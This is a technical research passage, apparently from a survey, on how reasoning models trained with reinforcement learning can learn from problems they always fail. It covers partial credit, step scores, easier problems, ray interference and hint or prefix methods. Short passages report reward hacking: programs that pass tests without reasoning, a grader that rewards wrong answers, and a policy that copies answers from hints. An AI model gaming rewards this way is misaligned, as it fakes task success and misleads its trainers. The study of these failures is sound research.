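Li and colleagues looked for an explanation in 392 problems for which the DeepSeek model's group contained no complete solution. They found a correct program for each problem, applied one small update from the graded rewards and measured whether the correct program became more probable. On average, its probability hardly changed. When they added a rewritten correct program to the group, the same kind of update raised the probability noticeably. The graded rewards varied, so sparsity wasn't the problem, but the updates from different failed programs often pointed in opposite directions and largely cancelled out.

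This test measures only one small step towards one particular correct program, whereas Sun and colleagues' model needed many steps and could have gained from changes such as learning the format. The test still shows that variation in reward within a group does not guarantee useful learning.

*Beyond Binary* (2026) also builds rewards from partly passed tests. It uses these rewards instead of learned reward models, which provide more feedback but are expensive and can contradict the test results.

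### High scores for the wrong attempts

Scoring programs by the share of tests they pass can rank one whose approach won't work above one that is nearly correct. In an example from Li and colleagues, the task is to produce a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other entries in the original grid, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies all the entries together and then divides by each entry. It passes 84 percent of the tests before the numbers get so large that it runs out of time. Another program takes a more promising approach but fails because of a logical error. The second program receives a lower reward, although fixing it would be more useful.

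To see how common this was, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare the failed programs with correct ones and label each failed program as either needing a small repair or taking a wrong approach. In 318 of the 392 problems, the group contained both kinds. In 116 of those, the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. In 225 of the 392 problems, the update encouraged at least one program with a wrong approach and discouraged at least one repairable program. Because a language model assigned the labels, the exact counts are uncertain.

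GRPO can weight a small difference in partial credit as heavily as a full solution. If 15 programs each pass three of 20 tests and a sixteenth passes four, dividing by the standard deviation gives the sixteenth the same advantage as the only correct program in a pass-or-fail group of 16. Li and colleagues suggest that this scaling may explain why graded rewards gave a larger early lead with GRPO than with RLOO.

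Some tests can be passed without any reasoning. In an accept-or-reject puzzle like HAS, if rejection is correct for half the tests, a program that rejects every tape earns half the reward without reading any of them. Switching to a pass-or-fail reward removes this incentive, which is a good reason to use partial credit only as a warm-up.

A model that grades reasoning can be exploited too. Tu and colleagues compared training that gave wrong answers partial credit for their reasoning with training that gave them none. With partial credit, 34.2 percent of wrong answers got a reasoning score of at least 3 out of 5, and the trained model's accuracy was 39.1 percent, compared with 45.7 percent without it. The accuracy gap is only three of the 46 test problems, so the high scores for wrong answers are the stronger evidence. Giving every wrong answer zero prevents this kind of exploitation, but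 it also removes the signal from groups in which every attempt fails.

### The price of step scores

Step scores based on sampled continuations are harder to exploit because they depend on verified final answers. Their main drawback is the number of extra tokens they require. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each rollout at five places and sampled four continuations from each cut. If the cuts are evenly spaced and the solutions are about equally long, the continuations total ten times the length of the original rollout. They would then make up 10/11, or 91 percent, of all generated tokens, which matches the share that Singh and colleagues measured.

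They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder MATH problems, with and without step scores. After the same number of updates, the model with step scores was 1.5 percentage points ahead. But the same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with plain GRPO and only 50 with step scores, which left the model with step scores 14.3 points behind. At equal training time, it was 7.8 points behind. This gap was smaller because the continuations are only generated and scored, which takes less time per token than training on them.

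Using one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the gap to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal training time. In a longer experiment, Singh and colleagues gave four versions the training time plain GRPO took to use up its token budget. The two best, one with a single continuation per cut and one modelled on VinePPO, were each 1.1 points behind plain GRPO.

VinePPO did better in its original experiments, where it outperformed GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Those experiments used models already fine-tuned on the task and nine continuations at every reasoning step, so Singh and colleagues tested an adaptation of the original method.

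Singh and colleagues also trained a lightweight predictor to estimate success from the model's internal states, so they no longer needed the continuations. The better version scored 0.7 points above plain GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points below it at equal training time, because fitting the predictor took extra time.

A step score that points in the right direction can still do harm if it is weighted too heavily. In a separate set of short runs, Singh and colleagues added step scores to GRPO's advantages with different weights. Low weights left accuracy about the same as with plain GRPO. With a high weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 percent, although the updates still agreed closely with an independent estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The model's outputs became much more random and moved far from those of the starting model, which suggests that it had over-optimized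 the step scores.

The main token-matched comparison uses a model in the middle range, since plain GRPO ended at about 41 percent accuracy. On problems that the model almost never solves, the continuations would use about as many tokens, but nearly all of them would fail.

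## Does practice on easier problems unlock the harder ones?

Another way to get a signal from problems that a model always fails is to keep the pass-or-fail reward and add easier problems to the training set. The policy uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on the easy ones may raise its success rate on the hard ones until some groups of rollouts for the hard problems contain a correct answer.

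A moderate improvement in basic skills can greatly raise a model's success rate on long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the success rate is 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, and there is a 73 percent chance that 128 attempts all fail. If practice on easier problems raised each step to 60 percent, the success rate would be 7.8 percent, and the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts would rise from 4 to 73 percent.

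Experiments have given conflicting results. On a graph puzzle, adding easier puzzles let a model learn a task it had never scored on, but in competition mathematics, adding easier problems made a model learn less from the hard ones.

### A puzzle that four algorithms could not learn

A star graph has a centre with several branches running outwards. The prompt lists the graph's connections and names a target at the end of one branch, and the model must write out the path from the centre to the target. Prakash and Buvanesh trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on graphs with ten branches of length 10 (10-by-10 graphs). A model that picked a branch at random and followed it correctly would succeed one time in ten. Before this training, the model never succeeded, so it must also have made mistakes in following branches.

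Like VinePPO and progress rewards, Dr. GRPO and best-of-N-aware fine-tuning stayed at zero. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains for at least one success in N attempts, so it gives rare successes extra weight. But when nearly every attempt failed, it penalized the failures so heavily that the model began to repeat the same characters. A stronger KL penalty prevented the repetition but produced no successes. All four methods did learn 3-by-3 graphs, on which the untrained model succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

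Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing the different sizes in equal shares.

| Added to the 10-by-10 graphs | 10-by-10 graphs solved? | Strategy in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches of length 5 | Yes, about 85% | Not described |
| 2 branches of length 5 | No | Often checks two branches, then answers |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No | Looks up the target in the list, with no backtracking |
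| All three | Yes | Not described |

In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and almost nothing else. When the easy graphs have two branches, checking both is enough to find the target, so checking more never earned extra reward. When they have branches of length 2, the target is next to the centre, and the model can find it without following a branch or returning from a dead end. The 5-by-5 graphs require both skills. A model that could follow two branches to the end would find the target in a fifth of the 10-by-10 graphs, but the model solved almost none of them, so branch length was probably an obstacle too.

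A model trained only on 5-by-5 graphs solved about 65 percent of 10-by-10 graphs, so most of the improvement came from the easier graphs. Once the model could solve some of the harder graphs, they could provide a training signal too.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend adding every available level of difficulty, because it is hard to know in advance which one will help. Their evidence is a single mixture, which included the 5-by-5 graphs that had already worked. A mixture without those graphs would have shown whether a model can learn to check many branches from one kind of graph, learn to follow long branches from another, and combine the two. In a blog post about the work, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) stress that they tested only graph search.

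### Hard mathematics problems with easy ones added

Qu and colleagues got the opposite result. They selected problems from three mathematics datasets that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens each. They trained the model with GRPO on 256 of these hard problems, alone or together with easy problems that the untrained model solved about 30 percent of the time. AIME and HMMT in the table are mathematics competitions whose problems served as separate tests.

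| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.57% | 7.42% | 48.13% | 29.06% |
| 256 hard | 13.55% | 32.89% | 49.58% | 31.04% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.22% | 23.81% | 57.19% | 37.19% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.24% | 25.12% | 61.88% | 37.03% |

The untrained model's success rate on the hard problems was low but not zero. At eight rollouts per problem, one pass over all 256 problems would produce about 12 correct rollouts, though the training limit of about 16,000 tokens probably reduced that number somewhat. The run on hard problems alone therefore had something to learn from at the start, unlike the runs on 10-by-10 graphs.

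Adding 1,000 easy problems instead of 256 cut pass@1 on the hard problems to about a quarter of its value, but left pass@16 about the same. The model could still solve a similar share of the hard problems at least once in 16 attempts, but any single attempt was much less likely to succeed.

The easy problems were still a reasonable choice of training data. The hard-problem scores come from problems in the training set, and the ranking is nearly reversed on the two competitions. Training on hard problems alone raised the AIME score by only 1.5 points, while adding 1,000 easy problems raised it by almost 14. Much of what the model learned from the hard problems alone may have been specific to those 256 problems.

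When Qu and colleagues added easy problems to the training mixture, pass@32 on the hard ones rose faster at first, then levelled off below the score from training on hard problems alone. Adding even easier problems, with a starting success rate of about 60 percent, left even fewer hard problems solvable. Less practice on hard problems could explain part of the loss, since only about a fifth of each batch is hard if a trainer draws evenly from 256 hard and 1,000 easy problems. But less practice alone would make progress slower, and here progress was faster at first.

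### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to ray interference, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, described before reasoning models existed. It requires two conditions. Learning one task must make the model worse at another, and the model must learn faster from tasks on which it already succeeds. The second condition usually holds when a model generates its own training data, because a model that rarely succeeds generates few useful examples. (The name comes from a plot of the learning paths that looks a bit like a ray, the fish.)

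Their smallest example has two situations and two actions. Action 1 is right in the first situation and action 2 in the second. Each situation has its own parameter, and a third parameter makes action 1 more likely in both, so raising it helps in one situation and hurts in the other. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates, and write a₁ for p₁(1 − p₁) and a₂ for p₂(1 − p₂). Under the plain policy gradient, the first success rate changes at the rate

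dp₁/dt = a₁(2a₁ − a₂)

The 2a₁ term is what the model learns from rewards in the first situation, and the a₂ term is the damage from learning in the second. The success rate p₁ falls when a₂ is more than twice a₁. If p₂ is 50 percent, this happens whenever p₁ is below about 15 percent.

Suppose the model starts with a success rate of 1 percent in the hard situation and 30 percent in the easy one. Integrating the equations shows that by the time the easy one reaches 90 percent, the hard one has fallen to about 0.2 percent. When the easy one reaches 99 percent, the hard one is at 0.08 percent and still falling. It starts to recover only when there is almost nothing left to learn from the easy situation. Because the plain gradient is so slow at low success rates, the recovery takes more than ten times as long as it would have taken to train on the hard situation alone, starting from 1 percent.

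With eight situations that all conflict, Schaul and colleagues observed a series of plateaus, each exponentially longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared under supervised training on the correct actions, even though the situations still conflicted. Supervised updates don't shrink when the success rate is near zero.

Language models are more complex, and two mathematics problems needn't conflict. To test whether real problems interfere with each other, Qu and colleagues trained a model on just one hard problem and one easy one. They tried two easy problems, one very similar to the hard problem and the other the least similar, measuring similarity by comparing numerical representations of the problems' texts. Before training, the model did about equally well on both easy problems.

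The model quickly learned either easy problem. When the easy problem was unrelated, the model then took much longer to learn the hard problem than when it trained on the hard problem alone. The effect of the related problem is less clear, because the main text reports slightly faster learning than with the hard problem alone, but a figure caption reports that the model needed many more steps. In either case, the model learned the hard problem faster with the related problem than with the unrelated one. The two easy problems took up the same share of the training data, so a lack of practice on the hard problem can't explain that difference. The experiment covers only one hard problem, so it can't show how common such interference is.

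### When an easy problem outweighs a hard one

The two-situation calculation extends to any pair of problems. The gradient of a problem's success rate is p(1 − p) times v, where v is the direction that separates its correct rollouts from its incorrect ones. If a trainer applies the plain policy gradient to a hard problem h and an easy problem e together, the logarithm of the hard problem's odds, p/(1 − p), changes at the rate

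p_h(1 − p_h) · |v_h|² + p_e(1 − p_e) · (v_h · v_e)

The first term comes from the hard problem's rollouts and the second from the easy problem's. If the success rates are 0.1 percent and 50 percent, the factors multiplying these terms are 0.001 and 0.25.

The easy problem's influence depends on the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If v_h and v_e have the same length, the easy problem has more influence than the hard problem's own rollouts once the absolute value of the cosine exceeds 0.004. GRPO gives rare successes more weight, which raises this threshold to only about 0.06.

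This explains how easy problems can have such different effects. When a model almost never solves a problem, its success rate depends mostly on what it learns from other problems. Training on easier problems can unlock the hard one if the required skills overlap slightly, or make success even less likely if they conflict slightly. The formula describes one small step with very large groups, and the directions change during training, so it can't predict the outcome of a whole run.

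### Small steps and large gaps

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, study the favourable case, in which easy and hard problems need the same skill and differ only in length. Each problem is a chain of L operations. Their model can already perform every operation, but it has to learn which instruction in the prompt to use at each step. Its success rate is roughly Δᴸ, where Δ measures how reliably it takes the right step, and the update from the problem is proportional to

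Δᴸ(1 − Δ)

For a long chain, this is tiny until Δ is fairly high. It shrinks again as Δ approaches 1.

A model that trains on chains of several lengths at once learns the short ones first, which makes it more reliable on the longer ones. Huang and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum because the model moves from easy to hard problems without anyone ordering them.

How well this works depends on how much the chain length increases at each stage. Suppose, as a simplification, that each step is equally reliable in short and long chains. Then a model that solves a chain with probability p solves one R times as long with probability pᴿ. If it solves the short chain 50 percent of the time, it solves a chain three times as long 12.5 percent of the time, but one seven times as long only 0.8 percent of the time. In the theory, success falls faster with length than this, because a longer prompt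 contains more instructions that the model can confuse with the right one.

Huang and colleagues prove that if each chain length is only a few times the previous one, the model starts to improve on the next length while it is still learning the current one, which they call a relay. If the gaps are large, the model masters one length and then gets almost no reward on the next for a long time, until its success rate rises quickly from 1 to 99 percent. During that time, small updates from the nearly solved short chains keep improving Δ. In this theory, a filter that dropped those chains as too easy would remove the updates that eventually make the longer ones learnable.

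In a test of this idea, a small network that matches the theory learned chains of 5 operations when trained on one length at a time, but made almost no progress on chains of 15 or 45. When it trained on a mixture of all three lengths, progress on the shorter chains carried over to the longer ones. With a mixture of only 5 and 35, success on the longer chains stayed near zero throughout.

In the second test, language models multiplied two numbers with the same number of digits. The reward was 1 for the exact product and 0 otherwise. When trained on numbers of a single length, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90 percent accuracy within 100 steps on three or four digits, but its accuracy on five digits stayed at zero for 1,000 steps. Qwen3-4B-Base learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and some of this skill carried over to numbers with up to nine digits.

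Huang and colleagues then trained each model on a mixture with small gaps between sizes and on one with large gaps. The small-gap mixture had every size from 3 to 9 digits for the smaller model and 4, 6 and 10 digits for the larger one. The large-gap mixture had 3, 6 and 9 digits for the smaller model and 4, 10 and 18 for the larger one. With small gaps, the models learned the sizes in order and made some progress on the largest. With large gaps, success on the middle size had a long plateau, and success on the largest stayed at zero for all 1,000 training steps. These runs support the predicted plateaus, but they did not show the sudden improvement on the largest problems.

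The comparison is fairer for the smaller model than for the larger one, because the smaller model's largest problems had 9 digits in both mixtures. These problems made up a seventh of the small-step mixture and a third of the large-gap mixture, so the model did better on them with the small-step mixture despite getting less than half as much practice. For the larger model, the largest problems had 18 digits in one mixture and 10 in the other, and 18-digit problems are much harder.

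### Why the results differ

I think the star-graph and mathematics results differ mainly in how much the easy and hard problems have in common. The same search procedure solves 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 graphs, and multiplication also uses one method at every size. Qu and colleagues chose their 256 easy problems by success rate, not by whether the problems needed the same methods as the hard ones. The puzzles that Sun and colleagues used as preparation for HAS also support this explanation, since REGEX and COMPR were about equally difficult but only REGEX helped.

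The size of the gap between easier and harder problems also matters, but a single measure of difficulty can't capture it. Both unhelpful kinds of star graph were easier than 10-by-10 graphs, but each let the model succeed without a skill that 10-by-10 graphs require. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their theory, in which harder problems are only longer. In practice, hard problems may require rarer skills or come from a different subject.

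The two studies also had different baselines. Training on 10-by-10 graphs alone taught the model nothing, so adding other graphs could hardly do harm. But training on hard mathematics problems alone already worked fairly well. To improve on that, the easy problems had to help enough to make up for any conflict and for the rollouts they used.

Mathematics datasets usually already contain a range of difficulty, but this doesn't seem to be enough for models to learn the hardest problems. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) examined 2,000 competition problems and found 147 that Qwen3-1.7B failed in all 64 attempts. Most of these provided no signal throughout training. This agrees with Koyluoglu's finding that a model of the same size barely improved on problems it had always failed. Training on a broad mixture can raise a model's average score without unlocking many of the hardest problems.

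### Putting problems in order

A trainer can also present easy problems first and harder ones later, and Prakash and Buvanesh describe several versions of this idea. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles with adjustable difficulty, models learned faster when the puzzles went from easy to hard. The e3 method raises the token budget along with the difficulty, so the model has room to chain together more of what it has learned. SEC chooses the next problems according to how quickly the model is improving on each kind.

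In *Multi-Stage Curriculum GRPO for Countdown*, a Stanford student project, Yu and Ranjith train a model in several stages on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They report that their method gets training started without partial credit where every attempt had scored zero. Verma's restart with an easier task worked the same way.

An easy-to-hard schedule avoids the rollouts that a mixture uses on hard problems before the model can solve any of them. Under GRPO, those rollouts waste compute but do no other harm. A mixture doesn't require ranking the problems or deciding when to move on, and if the steps in difficulty are small enough, the model still learns to solve the problems in order of difficulty.

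But a schedule doesn't prevent interference. In the two-situation example, training only on the easy situation until its success rate reaches 99 percent lowers the hard one's success rate from 1 percent to 0.07 percent, about as much as training on both at once does. Choosing easy problems that share skills with the hard ones probably matters more than the order.

### Building easier problems from hard ones

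A trainer can make related easier problems from a hard one. *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026) takes a reference solution and turns its intermediate results into a series of questions with checkable answers, ending with the original problem. A model that answers the first two questions and fails the rest still receives some reward. Compared with GRPO, this raised the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.9 for Qwen3-14B-Base. The subproblems didn't have to be carefully curated or come from a very strong model.

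Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, go further and use hard problems as templates for new ones. Their method has four steps:

1. Strong "teacher" models solve a hard problem, and the trainer keeps a solution with the right answer.
2. A teacher splits the problem into up to three easier ones, then splits those again, to a depth of at most three. The trainer keeps a split only if seeing the easier problems with their solutions helps a weaker model solve the harder one.
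3. A teacher writes new, somewhat harder versions of the easiest problems and combines them into larger ones, following the structure of the original.
4. The trainer keeps the new problems that the model being trained solves in one to seven of eight attempts, with at least one correct solution that finishes within the token limit.

The combining step affects how many usable problems the method produces. Lu and colleagues started with about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, had failed in all eight attempts. The full method produced at least one usable problem for 74.7 percent of them. Asking a teacher for variations did so for 43.8 percent, often with only superficial changes.

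After training on the new problems, the model had another eight attempts at each of the original ones.

| Model | Solved at least once | Correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, second sample | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Trained on simple variations | 23.2% | 7.0% |
| Trained on MagicBeanStalk problems | 25.0% | 8.5% |

Practice on related problems clearly helped, since the improvement was larger than luck would explain, judging by a second sample from the untrained model. But three-quarters of the hard problems still had no correct solution in eight attempts. The full method solved 22 more of them than the simple variations did, a difference that could be due to chance.

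Some of the problems may also have been hard only because of the token limit of about 16,000. In a related set, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b failed on every attempt fell from 33.1 to 10.6 percent when the limit was raised to 64,000. Learning to write shorter solutions could therefore account for some of the newly solved problems.

The benchmark scores show a similar effect. At the training limit, MagicBeanStalk raised the model's average on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8 percent, while training on existing problems that the model sometimes solved raised it to 67.0 percent. When Lu and colleagues doubled the limit for testing, the untrained model reached 75.9 percent, and the MagicBeanStalk model's lead over it shrank to 1.5 points. The model trained on existing problems scored 3.9 points below the untrained one.

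The gain held up better on 47 much harder competition problems. With the doubled limit, the untrained model solved 16.2 percent of them and the MagicBeanStalk model solved 27.1 percent. The model trained on simple variations solved 20.6 percent, and the one trained on existing problems solved 18.9 percent. This is the study's best evidence that constructed problems can extend what a model can solve, although the 10.9-point gain over the untrained model amounts to only about five problems.

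The method depends on teacher models that can already solve the hard problems, so it can't help with a problem that no available model can solve. Its teachers included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Prakash and Buvanesh mention an alternative, Self-Questioning Language Models, in which a model writes its own tasks and checks, but the model's mistakes in those checks can end up in the rewards.

Even strong teachers make errors. Three other models reviewed the answers to 150 of the new mathematics problems. All three rejected 8 percent of the answers, and a majority accepted only 80 percent. The reviewers are probably wrong in some cases, since the problems are difficult. Filtering out problems on which the model never matches the answer key won't remove a problem with a wrong key if the model occasionally makes the same mistake as the teacher.

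## Can hints and partial solutions start the learning?

MagicBeanStalk replaces a hard problem with easier ones. A trainer can also keep the hard problem and put the first part of a solution in the prompt, so the model only has to finish it. In the earlier example of five independent steps, each with a 30 percent chance of success, only about 4 percent of groups of 16 rollouts contain a correct one. If the prompt supplies the first three steps, 78 percent do.

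The opening steps given to the model have to come from a correct solution. VinePPO also samples continuations from partway through an attempt, but the attempts are the policy's own, and on a hard problem most of them have already gone wrong by that point. What the model learns when given these steps must also carry over to the problem alone, because it won't have them in use.

The idea is older than reasoning models. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists precursors, including 2018 work by Salimans and Chen on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen started each episode near the end of a recorded human run and moved the starting point earlier as the agent improved.

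A combination lock shows how many tries partial solutions can save. Suppose a task needs ten correct binary choices in a row and gives a reward only at the end. Random attempts from the start succeed on average once in 1,024 tries. An agent that starts with nine choices already made correctly needs two tries on average to find the tenth. If it remembers that choice and then starts one step earlier each time, it needs about 20 tries in total. Setlur and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the length of the solution for ordinary reinforcement learning, but only polynomially for their method, which trains from prefixes.

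### Starting from a human solution

Before turning to hints, Qu and colleagues tried to make their model explore more on its own. An entropy bonus and a looser clipping limit made its outputs increasingly random without making more of the hard problems solvable. Training for pass@k instead of single-attempt success did worse than the ordinary reward. Their method, POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), instead uses a human-written solution to each hard problem:

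1. Cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and let the untrained model continue from each. Keep the shortest prefix from which it succeeds at least once. If no prefix works, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
2. Write a guided version of the problem, with the prefix in the prompt and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions.

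The model trains only on its own continuations of the prefix, and each problem's prefix stays the same throughout training. The table compares POPE with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning on the same 256 hard problems. All scores are for problems without hints.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 15.50% | 42.53% | 53.12% | 37.81% |
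| POPE with 256 easy problems | 14.32% | 38.93% | 58.75% | 38.12% |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems | 13.98% | 36.42% | 62.01% | 40.45% |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.00% | 12.37% | 33.89% | 24.50% |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes with correct continuations | 5.14% | 24.50% | 38.12% | 30.08% |

Ordinary GRPO on the hard problems alone reached 13.55 percent at pass@1 and 32.89 percent at pass@16. Guidance raised pass@1 by only 2 points but pass@16 by almost 10, so it mostly helped the model solve more problems within 16 attempts, without making the model much more reliable on them.

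Guidance helped far more when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems. Without guidance, pass@1 on the hard problems had been 2.24 percent. Some of this gain may come from extra practice, since including both guided and unguided versions raises the hard problems' share of the training set from a fifth to a third. But in the experiment with one hard and one easy problem, the model needed fewer rollouts to learn the hard problem when it had guidance. The benefit for other problems was smaller. With the 1,000 easy problems included, guidance raised the HMMT score by 3.4 points and left the AIME score almost unchanged.

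### How the learning carries over

Qu and colleagues attribute the transfer to intermediate points in a solution from which success is fairly likely. Guidance takes the model to such a point, where it can learn to finish. An unguided rollout then earns a reward if it reaches such a point on its own, which is easier than finding a whole solution.

The model might never reach the middle of a human solution unaided, but Qu and colleagues think backtracking overcomes this difficulty. Reasoning models often recheck earlier steps or start again, so a guided rollout also passes through points much nearer the beginning of the problem, and the model learns to succeed from those too.

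To test this, Qu and colleagues changed the instruction in the guided prompts to tell the model to continue without repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the partial solution. After training with the new instruction, the model solved more of the guided problems, but its pass@32 on the unguided ones was lower than with the original instruction. On one problem that they examined in detail, its unguided answer also no longer resembled the human solution. These results support their explanation, although the new instruction may have changed other things, such as how long the model reasoned.

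Setlur and colleagues found signs that the transfer involves more than reaching points in a solution that are familiar from training. They trained a model only on prefixed versions of a single problem and counted which theorems its answers mentioned. At first, about 90 percent of the answers used the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which appeared in more than half of the prefixes. That share fell steadily during training, while mentions of Dirichlet's theorem rose from under 2 percent. The same shift appeared when the model answered the problem without a prefix, a version it was not trained on. Since the model was abandoning the approach in the prefix, it had evidently learned more than how to finish that approach.

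Setlur and colleagues call this back-generalization and attribute it to shared parameters, because an update that changes how the model answers the prefixed problem also changes how it answers the bare one. The theorem counts come from only two problems. In another experiment, they put a different problem and its full solution in the prompt. When the two problems needed the same strategy, this training raised pass@4 on the target problem to 63 percent, compared with 18 percent for ordinary training on that problem alone, and raised pass@4 on the problem in the prompt to 60 percent. An unrelated problem in the prompt gave no such benefit. Unrelated easy problems also failed to help in Qu and colleagues' experiments.

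### Why not train on the solution itself?

In Qu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the model to reproduce human solutions, which seems simpler than building prefixes from them, lowered its AIME 2025 score from 48.13 percent before training to 33.89 percent. Many passes over the solutions made the model memorize them, which left its outputs with too little variety for later reinforcement learning. Stopping the fine-tuning early left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one. Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning solved barely more hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

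Fine-tuning can work when the training text resembles the reasoning a model would produce. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, had a larger reasoning model write solutions while a tutor model compared them with a reference. When an attempt stalled, the tutor cut it back to the last useful paragraph and inserted a hint in the larger model's style, and the larger model continued from there. After fine-tuning on about 2,000 of the finished solutions, most of which contained at least one hint, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 64.4 percent on AIME 2024 to 2026, compared with 60.6 percent after fine-tuning on the larger model's unedited attempts. On olympiad proofs, the average mark was 1.15 out of 7 with the finished solutions and 0.97 with the unedited attempts.

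POPE's experiments used the same small model, so fine-tuning itself probably did not cause the damage there. The terse human style is a more likely cause, though Qu and colleagues also had far fewer solutions to train on.

### Prefixes from earlier successes

PrefixRL, the method in *Reuse your FLOPs*, takes its prefixes from correct attempts that the untrained model or another model has already produced, so it doesn't need human solutions. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had failed in all 512 attempts, then kept sampling until they had one correct attempt at each. They cut each correct attempt at three random points between 40 and 80 percent of its length, which gave them 3,000 prefixed problems. The model then trained on these and the 1,000 original problems, again without any update on the prefixes.

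Finding these successes takes a lot of compute. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, one success takes 1,000 rollouts on average, so finding one for each of a thousand such problems would take about a million. Setlur and colleagues count this sampling in their comparison, and PrefixRL still reached the same training accuracy twice as fast as the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the successful attempts and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, PrefixRL's final accuracy on the bare training problems was more than three times the alternative's, a lead of over 45 percentage points. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct the lead was 30 points.

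Prefixes also reduce how much the model has to write. Three-quarters of the training problems had one, so the model wrote less than half as many tokens per batch as in ordinary training. PrefixRL raised the Llama model's pass@1 on AIME 2025, whose problems had no prefixes, from 38.2 to 61.3 percent.

Prefixes written by Qwen3-4B-Instruct worked about as well for the Llama model as its own prefixes did, and they took less sampling to collect. A team with successful attempts from earlier runs could avoid most of the initial computation.

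Setlur and colleagues also prove that adding prefixed problems doesn't change which policy is best, as long as the prefixes come from correct solutions that an optimal policy could produce. Such a policy solves the problems without prefixes and can also finish its own partial solutions. The proof covers only the best possible policy, so a model whose training ends long before that point may still do well only with prefixes.

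### Hints only after repeated failure

POPE and PrefixRL prepare their prefixes before training. *Scaf-GRPO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives hints only once the model's own learning has stalled. The hints go from abstract concepts to concrete steps, and the model gets only as much help as it needs to build a correct solution itself. With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 44.3 percent higher than with GRPO in relative terms; the gain in percentage points is smaller.

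A trainer can also start from one of the model's own failed attempts. *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) revises the attempt using only the known final answer. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. LatentRevise adjusts the embeddings of the first 80 percent of the failed attempt and leaves the model itself unchanged. Over ten small steps, it makes the correct answer more likely to follow and the original wrong ending less likely, while keeping the text close to the original reasoning.

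The model then writes a new ending from the adjusted opening. If the answer is right, the method converts the embeddings back into ordinary tokens and adds the result to the group of failed rollouts, so GRPO has a success to reinforce.

This produced at least one correct attempt for about 40 percent of the problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed in all 32 attempts. The model then trained only on the problems it had failed, which made up 47 percent of a set of about 14,000. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

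| Training on the failed problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 16.05% | 46.67% | – |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | 14.65% | 44.84% | 5.8 hours |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 17.71% | 50.69% | 9.6 hours |
| GRPO with LatentRevise, 8 rollouts | 18.13% | 53.51% | 7.2 hours |

LatentRevise beat GRPO with 16 rollouts by only 0.4 points at pass@1, but it took a quarter less time. On the full training set, its lead was 0.9 points for this model and 1.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

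Embeddings optimized towards a known answer could encode that answer without any reasoning that leads to it. LatentRevise therefore restricts each embedding to weighted averages of real token embeddings. Without this restriction, pass@32 fell to 26.14 percent, far below the untrained model's score. The restriction doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. LatentRevise checks the new ending before it converts the opening back into tokens, and the converted opening may no longer lead to that ending.

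### When the model learns to need the hint

The main danger of all these methods is that the model learns to use hints but gets no better at working without them. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) simulates the extreme case, in which a simple policy trains with the complete solution in view, including the final answer. The policy earned high rewards by copying the answer, but its accuracy without the solution was 1 percent, the same as guessing.

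Partial hints can cause a milder form of the problem, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call hinted reward shift in *Teach to Learn*. In their experiments, whenever all eight of the policy's attempts at a problem failed, it wrote its own hints from a reference solution and tried again with each one. For Qwen3-8B, the updates from attempts with hints were often nearly perpendicular to those from attempts without hints, so getting better at a problem with hints did little to help the model solve it without them. With several hints per problem, accuracy without hints rose faster at first and later declined.

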